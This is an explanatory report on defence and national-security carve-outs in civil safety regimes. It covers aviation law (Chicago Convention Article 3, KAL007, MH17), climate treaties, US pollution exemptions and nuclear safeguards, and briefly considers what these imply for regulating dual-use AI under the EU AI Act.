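# Military and national-security carve-outs in civil safety regimes, and what they imply for AI

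## What is a defence carve-out, and why do safety regimes have them?

A defence carve-out is a clause that exempts military or national-security matters from a civil rule. Most large civil safety regimes contain one. The treaty that governs international civil flight does not apply to military aircraft, European chemicals law lets governments exempt substances that their armed forces need, and the European Union's law on artificial intelligence excludes systems for defence. The clauses are often a sentence or two long, but their legal form varies a good deal. This form determines who may rely on the clause, who may object to it, and what duties the armed forces still have to everyone else.

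### Common rules and shared costs

Many of these rules belong to a harmonization regime, meaning an agreement or body of law under which several states apply the same or equivalent safety rules. Common rules let pilots and engineers who cross borders know what to expect. They also remove an economic reason for governments to hold back on safety. Suppose two countries each have a plant that sells the same solvent at 100 a tonne, and a filter to protect the neighbours would add 5 to that price. If only one country requires the filter, its plant loses customers to the other. Both governments therefore have a reason to hold back, and neither acts, even if voters in both countries would gladly pay the extra 5. If both countries require the filter from the same date, both prices rise together and neither plant gains an advantage.

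In aviation the common rule sets a minimum. The Chicago Convention (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944) requires each state to recognise the others' airworthiness certificates, provided that the requirements behind them meet or exceed the agreed minimum. A state that lowers its requirements below that minimum loses its claim to recognition abroad. Trade law also encourages common standards. Petros Mavroidis, a trade lawyer at Columbia University, explains in a United Nations lecture (*Exception Clauses in International Trade Law*, 2025) that since 1995 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must in principle use an international standard where one exists, unless they want a higher level of protection.

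How much a carve-out disturbs this arrangement depends on the kind of common rule. Fighter jets do not compete with airlines, so exempting them from civil airworthiness rules gives no airline an advantage, and the remaining worry is physical danger in shared airspace. But if a factory supplies both the army and the public, an exempt production line can undercut its civil competitors. If the rule caps a national total, others must make any cuts that the armed forces do not.

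The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries, illustrates the last case. It is more an environmental treaty than a safety treaty, but declassified White House papers show the bargaining over its military clauses in unusual detail. In Steinberg, Stern and colleagues (1998), *Climate Change/Military*, President Clinton's advisers recommended that he oppose any domestic limits on emissions from military operations and training. They put those emissions at 0.8 percent of the US carbon total and expected complaints from industries that would have to absorb the Pentagon's share. Although that share was small, the complaint would have been correct in principle, because emissions from domestic operations and training would still count towards the national total, according to an internal government note, *Climate Treaty and National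 Security* (1998).

### Exclusion, exemption, exception

Carve-outs take three main legal forms. An exclusion leaves a thing or activity outside a rule's scope, as Article 3 of the Chicago Convention does for military aircraft. With an exemption, the rule applies until an authority frees a particular case or class from it, as EU governments may do for defence needs under REACH, the Union's main chemicals law. An exception lets a state depart from a rule that applies to it and justify doing so on security grounds, as Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows.

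The difference matters in practice mainly because it affects the burden of proof, even though all three may leave the same conduct unpunished. Bartels and Paddeu (2020), introducing a collection of essays on exceptions in international law, compare killing a mosquito with killing a person in self-defence. A rule against killing people does not cover the mosquito, so nobody has to justify killing it. Killing a person in self-defence does fall under the rule and needs a reason. Mavroidis explains that a state invoking an exception must likewise show that it meets the conditions.

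Writers do not agree on the vocabulary. Mavroidis uses "exemption" for what this report calls an exclusion, and Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, counts seven techniques and argues that the choice of label may affect both the burden of proof and the deference a tribunal shows the state. There is also a dispute about whether a state that successfully pleads an exception has broken the rule. According to Henckels (2025), in *General and security exceptions and the question of compensation*, it has not under the case law of the WTO and the International Court of Justice, but a growing number of investment tribunals have made such states pay compensation anyway. A state is therefore most likely to have to answer for its conduct under an exception and least likely to under an exclusion.

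### Five questions to put to any carve-out

Legal form alone does not fully describe a carve-out, because two exclusions can differ more from each other than from an exemption. Five further questions help identify these differences.

1. What does it cover? A carve-out may attach to an object, a user, a use or a piece of information. The Pentagon in 1998 accepted emissions limits on its buildings and ordinary vehicles and wanted tactical aircraft and weapons systems left out, which is a line between objects within one organisation. A clause about users would have covered the whole department. A clause about information frees a state from reporting something, even where the rest of the regime still binds it.

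2. Who decides that a case falls within it? The drafters may have settled the matter in the text, an official may decide case by case, or the state that benefits may decide for itself. Lawyers call a clause self-judging when the state invoking it is the sole judge of whether its conditions are met.

3. Who can review that decision? The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a carve-out from review alone: a state may declare that it does not accept compulsory dispute settlement over its military activities, although the substantive rules continue to bind it. Even then somebody must decide what counts as military. In Damrosch (2016), *Military Activities in the UNCLOS Compulsory Dispute Settlement System*, the international lawyer Lori Fisler Damrosch describes how the tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration did so. It took China at its word that its island-building was civilian,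 and ruled on it, but declined to rule on a stand-off between the two sides' forces.

4. What residual duty remains? A residual duty is what the exempt party still owes to others. States that issue rules for their military aircraft must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". Under the Kyoto decisions, emissions from multilateral operations in line with the UN Charter stayed out of national totals, but governments still had to report them separately.

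5. How does a thing re-enter the civil rules? An exemption may simply run out. A state may also give up its carve-out, as Argentina did in October 2012, when it withdrew its declaration on military activities before bringing a case over a naval vessel that creditors had tied up in Ghana. The harder cases are surplus equipment, shared facilities and technology that moves back and forth between military and civil owners.

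### The reasons states give

The first reason is sovereignty. States are least willing to hand defence over to a common authority, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states alone. A second, more concrete reason is secrecy. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require governments that find evidence of a health risk abroad to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, as far as practicable. In 2006 the United States declared that it would not consider a notification practical if it undermined the ability of its armed forces to operate effectively. *USA Military Exemptions in International Treaty Law*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, explains the concern. A unit that came across an outbreak on a clandestine mission would have to report it, which could reveal the unit's location, and the WHO could not guarantee to keep the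 source confidential.

The argument from operational need would hold even if nothing were secret. If troops reported an outbreak, the WHO might ask them to help contain it, which would draw them away from their task. During the Kyoto climate negotiations, the American government feared that countries would hesitate to join a peacekeeping mission or supply an ally with fuel if the emissions counted against their own limits.

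Finally, states argue that war already has its own law. International humanitarian law, which regulates armed conflict, protects civilians through rules very different from those of peacetime, and some treaties exclude conduct that it governs. *Will the new ICAO-Beijing instruments build a Chinese wall* gives this as the reason the Beijing instruments, which make attacks on civil aviation a crime, leave out certain acts of armed forces during armed conflict. The argument is sound for the conduct of hostilities, but most carve-outs extend well beyond that. The law of war barely covers whether a transport aircraft on a peacetime training flight is fit to fly, or how a depot stores solvents. If the civil rules don't apply to those matters, what remains is whatever the armed forces require of themselves.

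Besides these public reasons, there is a bargaining reason for the clause, which the Kyoto papers illustrate: major powers might not join without it. Sperling, McGinty and colleagues (1997), *Kyoto -- Negotiating Guidance*, a memorandum that Clinton's advisers sent him as the conference opened, lists a national-security exemption among four issues likely to need his personal decision. The Defense Department had told the White House that the United States should not join unless the parties adopted a decision on emissions from surge operations, such as Desert Storm. Within the government, the Pentagon had first sought a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, but no other agency supported it. Hermann (2022), *National Security and Climate Change*, concludes from the documents that the final exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics would have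 liked, contrary to the common account of a large loophole.

The law of the sea offers better evidence because we can see which states used its military opt-out. Damrosch calls the opt-out critical in enabling certain states to ratify. By 2016, fewer than twenty-five of the 168 parties had ever invoked it, but they included China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, the four permanent members of the UN Security Council that had joined. A carve-out that most countries never use may still be necessary to get the most heavily armed ones to join.

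Granting a carve-out does not guarantee ratification, though. The United States was a leading proponent of the law-of-the-sea opt-out but had still not ratified when Damrosch wrote. It also secured the decision it wanted at Kyoto but never ratified that treaty. The Senate objected mainly that the treaty bound only industrialized countries, which is again the cost-sharing problem, and no military clause could have fixed that.

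Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The optimal design of international trade institutions* that escape clauses make trade agreements easier to reach but also erode their credibility, and that whether a clause is worth having depends on the penalty for using it. In their account, a state that uses the clause accepts the penalty voluntarily in order to stay in the agreement. Defence carve-outs seldom impose a penalty, however often states use them, so the argument for escape clauses supports them less strongly.

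### Reasons for suspicion

A carve-out removes a rule but not the hazard, so an outbreak that soldiers find and do not report spreads like any other. Iran, the only state to object to the American position on the health regulations, called it an attempt to place national interests above treaty obligations. The Australian Army article accepts the charge of a loophole, saying "That there is a loophole is the point". It argues that Washington has put the regulations into practice energetically and supports them with a military disease-surveillance network, and that the carve-out does not appear to have undermined them. That may well be right, but outsiders would not know if a force had withheld a report, so the evidence would look much the same either way.

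Efforts to avoid the cost of compliance tend to go together with broad readings of "security", as in recent American use of the Clean Air Act. The Act lets the president exempt a plant from certain limits on toxic emissions for up to two years. According to Columbia Law School's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, he must determine both that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interest. In March 2025 the administration invited companies to apply, and ProPublica (2026) reports that they needed only to send an email. It also reports that no president had used the power before and that the White House did not consult the scientists of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One applicant, which told the agency that its power plant was key to national security, used much of the plant's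 electricity to mine bitcoin.

The proclamation *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security* (Trump, 2025) justifies relief for some fifty chemical plants and refineries by citing military readiness, but also agriculture, health care, supply chains, dependence on foreign producers and the capital cost of compliance. By that reasoning, almost any large factory is a security asset. The president had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October 2026, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026), and about 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one.

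A White House spokesperson argued, in Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump’s Exemptions for Polluters* (2026), that the rule for plants that sterilize medical equipment would have forced closures and disrupted supplies that the country needs. A shortage of sterile equipment would be serious. But about 40 of the roughly 90 sterilizing plants received exemptions, and many companies had already begun to install the required equipment, so those that moved early may now bear a cost that some competitors have escaped, which common rules exist to prevent. Because these are civilian plants, the episode is weak evidence about how armed forces behave when they are exempt, but it is stronger evidence that an exemption is only as narrow as the official who grants it wants it to be.

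### Why AI raises the question

Most older carve-outs could rely on a physical difference, such as that between a warship and a ferry, or at least on a difference in ownership. Such differences are less useful for AI. A frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, is usually dual-use, with both civil and military applications, and a company can supply the same model to a hospital and an army. The EU's AI Act therefore draws its line by purpose, regardless of the user. Under *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, a civilian system that armed forces use unmodified falls outside the law for that use, a military system that police later use falls within it, and a system on the market for both purposes is covered from the start. The five questions then have to be asked about each use of a model, because the model may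 be identical in all of them.

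## How does the Chicago Convention deal with military aircraft?

Since 1944, the Chicago Convention has distinguished civil from military aircraft by how they are used. Its rules cover airlines and private pilots, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency created by the Convention, turns them into technical standards for 193 member states. The treaty deals with military aircraft only briefly, in the four short paragraphs of Article 3 and a later clause on war.

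### Article 3, paragraph by paragraph

Article 3(a) applies the Convention only to civil aircraft, not to state aircraft. A military transport therefore needs no certificate of airworthiness under the treaty, and its crew need no internationally recognised licences. Armed forces write their own airworthiness codes instead. If a military transport crashes abroad, the treaty does not require the inquiry that would follow an airliner crash, although ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) notes that states can choose to hold one under their own laws. State aircraft also lack the right that Article 5 gives civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights to cross another member's territory without first getting permission.

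Article 3(b) treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. Some lawyers read its word "deemed" as a presumption that evidence could overturn, so that a military flight might count as civil. ICAO's Secretariat rejected that reading, reasoning that drafters who meant it would have written "may be deemed" instead of "shall be deemed". It also took the list of three services to be complete. On that reading, government aircraft that fight fires, carry mail or fly a head of state are civil aircraft under the Convention, whatever other immunities they have.

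Paragraph (c) forbids state aircraft from flying over or landing in another state's territory without authorization. Governments generally negotiate this permission flight by flight through diplomatic channels (Stewart 2021, *Freedom of overflight*).

Paragraph (d), which began as a Swedish amendment at the Chicago conference, contains the residual duty of due regard for civil aircraft. Paragraphs (c) and (d) are a little odd alongside paragraph (a), because they impose obligations concerning state aircraft in a treaty that supposedly does not apply to them. In effect, the exclusion covers how a military aircraft is built, maintained and crewed, but only partly covers its effects on others.

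### Why the test is use

Earlier rules used other tests for whether an aircraft was military. Under the Paris Convention of 1919, the forerunner of the Chicago Convention, any aircraft commanded by a person in military service, detailed for the purpose, counted as military. The Treaty of Versailles, signed the same year, banned Germany from having an air force, so the Allies needed a way to distinguish forbidden warplanes from permitted airliners. Three committees of experts, meeting in Paris, Geneva and Washington between 1919 and 1922, each concluded that no measure could prevent the conversion of civil aviation to military purposes without also holding civil aviation back. The Allies' Supreme War Council insisted on rules anyway, which led to the Nine Rules of 1922. These classified aircraft by engine size, speed, useful load and similar criteria. It soon became clear that many civil aircraft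 met the military criteria, and the rules fell out of use.

Ownership works no better as a test. When the ICAO Council, the organization's governing body of elected states, debated the Secretariat's study in 1993, the Russian representative said that his country still called all the aircraft of Aeroflot, the national carrier, "state" aircraft, although they flew civil missions. An ownership test would have put the whole airline outside the Convention and kept any private aircraft hired by an army inside it. Pakistan's representative preferred to go by registration, which anyone can check. But a government could then put a troop transport on the civil register, and other states would have to challenge the misuse case by case.

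The Chicago drafting committee left no record of why it defined state aircraft by their use. Its American chairman, J. C. Cooper, wrote in 1949 that the language was deliberately vague, and that the test was whether a particular aircraft was actually in military, customs or police service at a particular time. On his reading, the same aircraft can be a state aircraft at one time and a civil aircraft at another. This fits the text, but his recollection does not settle the matter, since Canada's representative told the Council that Cooper's opinion may have changed in later writings.

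### Hard cases

A practical drawback of a use test is that the crew may not know whether their aircraft counts as civil or state. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations raised this problem at the ICAO Assembly in 1986, 1989 and 1992. Airline pilots sometimes flew airliners on military, police or customs business. A crew that thought such a flight was civil might cross a country without diplomatic clearance, and that country might then treat the plane as an intruding state aircraft. In 1989 the Assembly's Legal Commission rejected the pilots' request to make the question a top priority, by 25 votes to 21 with 12 abstentions. In 1992 the Assembly asked for the study.

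The Secretariat's answer was to look at all the circumstances of a flight. It listed eleven factors:

- the cargo
- the owner of the aircraft
- how far the military, customs or police control the operation
- the passengers, and whether the public can buy seats
- registration and markings
- secrecy, for example whether the operator files an ordinary flight plan
- the crew
- the operator
- whether the aircraft carries the documents that civil aircraft must carry
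- whether it flies to or over an area of conflict
- customs clearance

The list is not exhaustive, and the weight of each factor depends on the facts.

Suppose an army charters an airliner to carry troops. An airline operates the aircraft with a civilian crew, and it is on the civil register. But the passengers are soldiers, the public cannot buy seats, and the army decides where the aircraft goes. Because the test is how the aircraft is used, the passengers and purpose should outweigh the registration, and the flight most likely needs clearance as a state aircraft. If soldiers share the cabin with paying passengers, the answer is much less clear. Canada's representative thought the test was clear enough except for these mixed flights. Weapons in the hold do not decide the question alone, since Article 35 allows civil aircraft to carry munitions with the permission of the state they fly over.

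An air force that delivers food aid with its own aircraft and crew presents the opposite difficulty. Humanitarian aid is not one of the three services in Article 3, so on Cooper's reading the aircraft could be civil for that flight. But an air force flying under its own orders is arguably performing a military service whatever it carries. The Secretariat left open the similar case of an aircraft with a military crew that carries passengers or cargo for payment. It is prudent for the air force to ask for diplomatic clearance anyway. Governments that charter civil aircraft for relief work also face uncertainty about whether the aircraft count as civil, and Japan's representative told the Council that this caused his country serious problems.

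Article 8 deals with drones. It forbids anyone to fly an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" over another state, with no pilot on board, unless that state has given special authorization. Unlike Article 3, it depends partly on what the aircraft can do. But it covers only civil aircraft, so whether it applies to a drone still depends first on how the drone is used. A drone on customs patrol is a state aircraft, while the same model mapping forests for a ministry is a civil one. Both need permission to enter foreign airspace. The state operating them must control the forestry drone so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft" in areas open to them, but for the customs drone it owes only due regard for their safety.

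Each state initially decides for itself whether a flight is civil, and the ICAO Council can disagree only afterwards. In October 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir airliner to land in Sicily because it carried people believed to be connected with the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot regarded the flight as a civil charter, but the US government told the pilots' federation that it was a state aircraft, citing its exclusively state purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the mission. In February 1986 Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel questioned the Council's competence on the ground that this too was a state aircraft, while Libya produced the aircraft's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. Several Council members had doubts, but the Council condemned Israel. In both cases the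 intercepting state argued that the aircraft was not civil, which shows the weakness of a flexible test.

The Secretariat recommended that the Council adopt an official interpretation of Article 3. Ecuador's representative objected that the article's breadth was a virtue because it imposed no legal straitjacket on states. Russia's representative opposed letting each state interpret the terms for itself, saying this had led to tragedy before and could do so again. The Council sent the question to ICAO's Legal Committee. The wording of Article 3 has not changed since 1944.

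### Due regard over the high seas

A state can refuse a foreign military aircraft entry to its airspace or attach conditions, but no state has that power over the high seas. Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air binding there, but Article 3 limits them to civil aircraft. An airliner crossing an ocean follows a controller's clearance, which keeps it a set distance from other traffic. If a military crew has not told the controller where it is going, the controller cannot allow for its aircraft, and the airliner depends on the military crew's due regard.

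The Convention does not define "due regard". Read literally, Article 3(d) requires governments to write careful regulations but leaves the content to them. According to Maluf-Mas in the *American University International Law Review*, the US Defense Department requires crews to follow ICAO procedures in international airspace when practicable. On sensitive missions, crews may disregard air traffic control and take responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft themselves, for instance by flying in weather clear enough to see them or under radar surveillance.

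Other states have read more into the duty. China holds that it rules out foreign military operations in its exclusive economic zone, the sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls the natural resources. The United States rejects this. Their disagreement was behind the dispute in April 2001, when an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan and the Chinese pilot died. Washington accused the Chinese pilot of flying dangerously close, while Beijing objected to the intelligence-gathering itself. In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone, which crashed into the Black Sea. Russia complained that the drone had flown without using its transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and position, in an area Russia had designated for its operations in Ukraine. The United States complained of unsafe manoeuvres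 in international airspace.

Maluf-Mas concludes that ICAO should define due regard and require transponders, contact with air traffic control and minimum distances near disputed airspace. These two disputes support that conclusion less than they appear to, because Article 3(d) protects only civil aircraft and neither dispute involved one. The law of the sea separately requires states to have due regard for one another's use of the high seas. The underlying disagreements were also about surveillance and war zones, so a definition from a civil aviation body would not have resolved them.

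The safety of ordinary airline traffic is a better argument for common rules. An airliner's collision-avoidance equipment detects other aircraft through their transponders, so it cannot detect a military aircraft whose transponder is off. But reconnaissance crews switch transponders off to avoid being tracked, and a rule against this would forbid some of the flights for which armed forces most want freedom. I expect the major air forces would refuse it. In 2015, ICAO's European office acknowledged, in guidance quoted by Maluf-Mas, that leaving the matter to each state had produced "a wide diversity of military regulations". The danger extends beyond the oceans, as the collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington showed in January 2025.

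### Korean Air Lines 007 and Article 3 bis

On 1 September 1983, a Korean Air Lines flight strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government said the airliner had been spying. At the time, the Convention did not expressly ban shooting at civil aircraft. Its closest provision required states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when issuing regulations for their military aircraft.

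In May 1984 an extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly adopted an amendment, Article 3 bis, in which states recognize that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and that an interception must not endanger the people on board. A state may still order an intruding civil aircraft to land. The article preserves states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence.

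The amendment needed 102 ratifications and had 70 by late 1993. It came into force on 1 October 1998, fourteen years after its adoption. The delay also held up the pilots' complaint, because the Assembly's Legal Commission decided in 1986 not to take up the definition of state aircraft until Article 3 bis was in force. That decision can be criticized, because the ban protects only civil aircraft and so depends on the definition. A government that has fired on an airliner flying on official business can argue, as the United States and Israel did after their interceptions, that the aircraft was never civil.

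Unlike the rest of the Convention, Article 3 bis applies according to the target. It bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, whether the shot comes from a fighter, a ship or a truck. Airworthiness rules apply to the aircraft being flown, and Article 3 exempts military aircraft from them. The treaty therefore restricts what armed forces may fire at but leaves them free to choose, maintain and crew their weapons.

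### MH17 before the ICAO Council

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk surface-to-air missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. All 298 people on board died. Australia and the Netherlands held Russia responsible in May 2018, and the three governments negotiated until Russia broke off the talks, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022). In March 2022 the two countries took the dispute to the ICAO Council under Article 84, which lets the Council decide disputes about the Convention that negotiation has not settled. Russia took part at first but withdrew in June 2024, saying it did not recognize ICAO's jurisdiction in the case, as Meduza reported in *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines*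 (2025).

On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were well founded in fact and in law, and that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. According to ICAO's announcement, this was the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states. The written decision followed on 30 June.

The main legal question was whether the Convention applied at all. Article 89 provides that in case of war the Convention "shall not affect the freedom of action" of the states affected, whether belligerent or neutral. The same holds for a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. War requires no such notice, so a state can first invoke the clause after the event. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano 2026) reports that Russia calls Article 89 a "military exclusion clause". If that is right, nothing a state does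 in an armed conflict can breach the Convention, and the Council had no competence to judge the case.

The Council read Article 89 more narrowly. In its view, force that complies with the UN Charter does not violate Article 3 bis, and neither do military operations that comply with international humanitarian law. This implies that unlawful force can violate it. On this reading, Article 89 works much like an exception, so somebody has to check whether the state's conduct was lawful.

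Both readings have problems. Russia's fits the broad wording of Article 89 better, and Article 3 bis would still cover peacetime interceptions such as that of the Korean airliner. Russia's reading would, however, remove the ban in wartime, when missiles are most likely to be in use. The Council's reading keeps the ban in place during war, but it requires a civil aviation body to apply the law of armed conflict. It also leaves Article 89 with little to add on this point, since Article 3 bis already preserves the right of self-defence.

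Pezzano proposes a third reading, in which a state that starts a war of aggression cannot rely on Article 89. He draws on draft articles by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, under which an aggressor may not suspend a treaty because of the war it caused if doing so would benefit it. He concedes that this argument would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of February 2022 as aggression, but no comparable finding exists for the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

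Russia claims freedom of action for the shootdown while also denying any involvement in it. Lawyers often plead in the alternative like this, and it is proper. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's fallback arguments concern the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the act to Russia and the scope of the Council's powers.

### The appeal, and what enforcement followed

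Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 18 September 2025, arguing that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" and that investigators had disregarded Russian evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). When Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complained that Council members represent states and are not independent judges, as TASS reported in *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. This is a fair description of how Article 84 works. The Convention bars parties to a dispute from voting on it but leaves the decision to governments, and the right of appeal to the Court is the main safeguard against a political verdict.

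The appeal also suspended the decision, because Article 86 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* suspends any Council decision under appeal unless it concerns the conduct of an airline. In that decision, the Council had ordered Russia to immediately begin good-faith negotiations with Australia and the Netherlands on full reparation, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Eleven Years Since the Downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (2025). At a briefing in November 2026, Zakharova described the decision as frozen and said the case had reached the merits, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The Netherlands and Australia will reply next, followed by oral hearings, which a Foreign Ministry lawyer expected to take a long time, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены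 решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026).

Even a final defeat would have few consequences for Russia under the Convention itself. Article 88 obliges the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state in default, the only penalty for states in the chapter on disputes. Article 87 contains a tougher sanction, which closes members' airspace to an offending airline, but there is no equivalent for military aircraft. Twelve years after the shootdown, proceedings under the Convention have led to a finding of breach and an order to negotiate, and neither is in effect.

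Other courts have gone further, at least formally. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a judgment that does not depend on the interpretation of Article 89. Political pressure has also had some effect. УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), a Ukrainian agency report, says that Russia did not put itself forward for the ICAO Council in November 2026 after Ukraine, the United States and European countries took a joint position. Ukraine's complaint was about breaches of aviation rules in general, so the MH17 finding may have had little to do with the outcome.

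The ICJ may soon have to consider the ban on weapons in another case. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the ICAO Council after Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Iran has appealed to the ICJ against a Council decision in those proceedings (ICJ, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025).

### Regulating the effect on civil traffic

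The Convention thus leaves military aircraft alone and regulates their effect on civil traffic. States can require a fighter to keep clear of airliners without inspecting it or knowing what it can do. Similarly, Article 9 lets a state close part of its airspace for reasons of military necessity without explaining what its forces do there. But the closed area must be of reasonable extent, the closure must apply to the state's own international airlines as well as foreign ones, and the state must notify the other members and ICAO, so that airlines know where not to fly.

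The arrangement does little to protect military aircrew or people living under military flight paths. It also depends on states to announce dangers they may prefer to play down. Article 9 allows a state to close its airspace but does not clearly require this when fighting on the ground makes it unsafe. When MH17 was shot down in July 2014, it was flying at 33,000 feet, and Ukraine had closed the airspace over the conflict area only up to 32,000 feet. Russia blames Ukraine for not closing it completely. The separatists and whoever supplied their missile had given no warning that they could reach an airliner at that height.

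## How do nuclear agreements treat military material and reactors?

Civil aviation has one main treaty with a short article about military aircraft, whereas nuclear energy has a separate agreement for each kind of danger, each with its own military clause. Governments negotiated most of these agreements through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes civil nuclear technology, sets safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agreements on accidents, waste and theft mostly leave military programmes alone. The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons cannot, because a government that wanted a bomb could then move its uranium into a military programme and turn the inspectors away. They set out a procedure, which no state has yet completed, for taking material out of inspection and putting it back.

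### Reactor accidents, waste and theft

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and the fuel and waste stores on the same site that serve it. It excludes army reactors on bases because they are not civil, and naval reactors because they are not land-based. It also excludes Russia's floating power station, which supplies electricity to an Arctic town. Research reactors and factories that make or reprocess fuel fall outside the convention too, whoever owns them, because they are not power plants.

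For the plants the treaty covers, a member state must require an operating licence, have a regulator inspect the plants, and keep that regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. It must also report to the other members, who meet at least every three years to review the reports. The treaty has no penalties and relies on pressure from those reviews. Even for civil plants, Article 27 lets a state protect national-security information, and the debates at the review meetings are confidential. Because the treaty does not cover military reactors, it does not require a licence or a separate regulator for them, or open them to questions from other governments. As with fighter jets, the worry is physical danger rather than unfair competition, in this case danger to the crew and to people living near the base.

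Spent fuel and radioactive waste have their own treaty, adopted in 1997 and reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2012). Article 3 excludes material "within military or defence programmes" unless a state declares it covered, but the treaty applies automatically once the material moves permanently into exclusively civilian programmes. For example, without a declaration, fuel from a retired submarine stays outside the treaty while the navy keeps it in its own store, or lends it to a civil store and may take it back. The treaty applies once the navy hands the fuel over permanently to a civil waste agency. The preamble adds that excluded material "should be managed in accordance with the objectives" of the treaty, which sets an aim but creates no duty to report.

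The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which deals with theft and sabotage, originally covered mainly civil material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to civil facilities and to material in use, storage and transport within a country. It still does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes", or to any nuclear facility that contains such material. On its wording, an entire civil plant is excluded if it stores a little military material, whereas the waste treaty's exclusion applies to the material itself. By the usual estimates, more than four-fifths of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which can be used to make weapons, is outside civil programmes. The preamble records an understanding that states protect military material stringently, but the treaty gives other members no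 means of checking.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, an older treaty adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, comes closer to the way aviation law handles military flights. It covers an accident in any reactor "wherever located" if the radioactive release could affect another country's safety. That includes a submarine's reactor, although the navy need not reveal its design. Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

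### Safeguards in states without nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on a model published as INFCIRC/153. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

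Safeguards work like a financial audit. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts for each "material balance area", such as a fuel factory or a reactor. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the amount on hand. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. An optional Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit other places and take environmental samples, because an audit of declared material cannot find a plant that the state has hidden.

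The NPT requires these safeguards on *peaceful* nuclear activities and forbids nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Some activities, mainly the propulsion of warships, are neither peaceful nor explosive. When governments negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, some wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. This led to paragraph 14, which has four steps.

1. **Declaration.** The state tells the IAEA which military activity it plans. It must make clear that this does not break an earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, for instance a promise to a foreign supplier. It must also make clear that it will not use the material in nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while safeguards are off.

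2. **Arrangement.** The state and the IAEA agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The IAEA's consent covers matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It involves neither approval of the military activity nor classified knowledge of it, and the IAEA must give it as promptly as possible.

3. **Non-application.** Ordinary safeguards stop, but only while the material is in the military activity. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.

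4. **Return.** Safeguards apply again as soon as the state brings the material back into a peaceful activity, for example by moving spent naval fuel into a civil store.

This is formally an exemption, but the IAEA has less power than authorities that grant exemptions usually have. The state decides whether to use the material for a military purpose, and the IAEA has a say only in how the exemption works.

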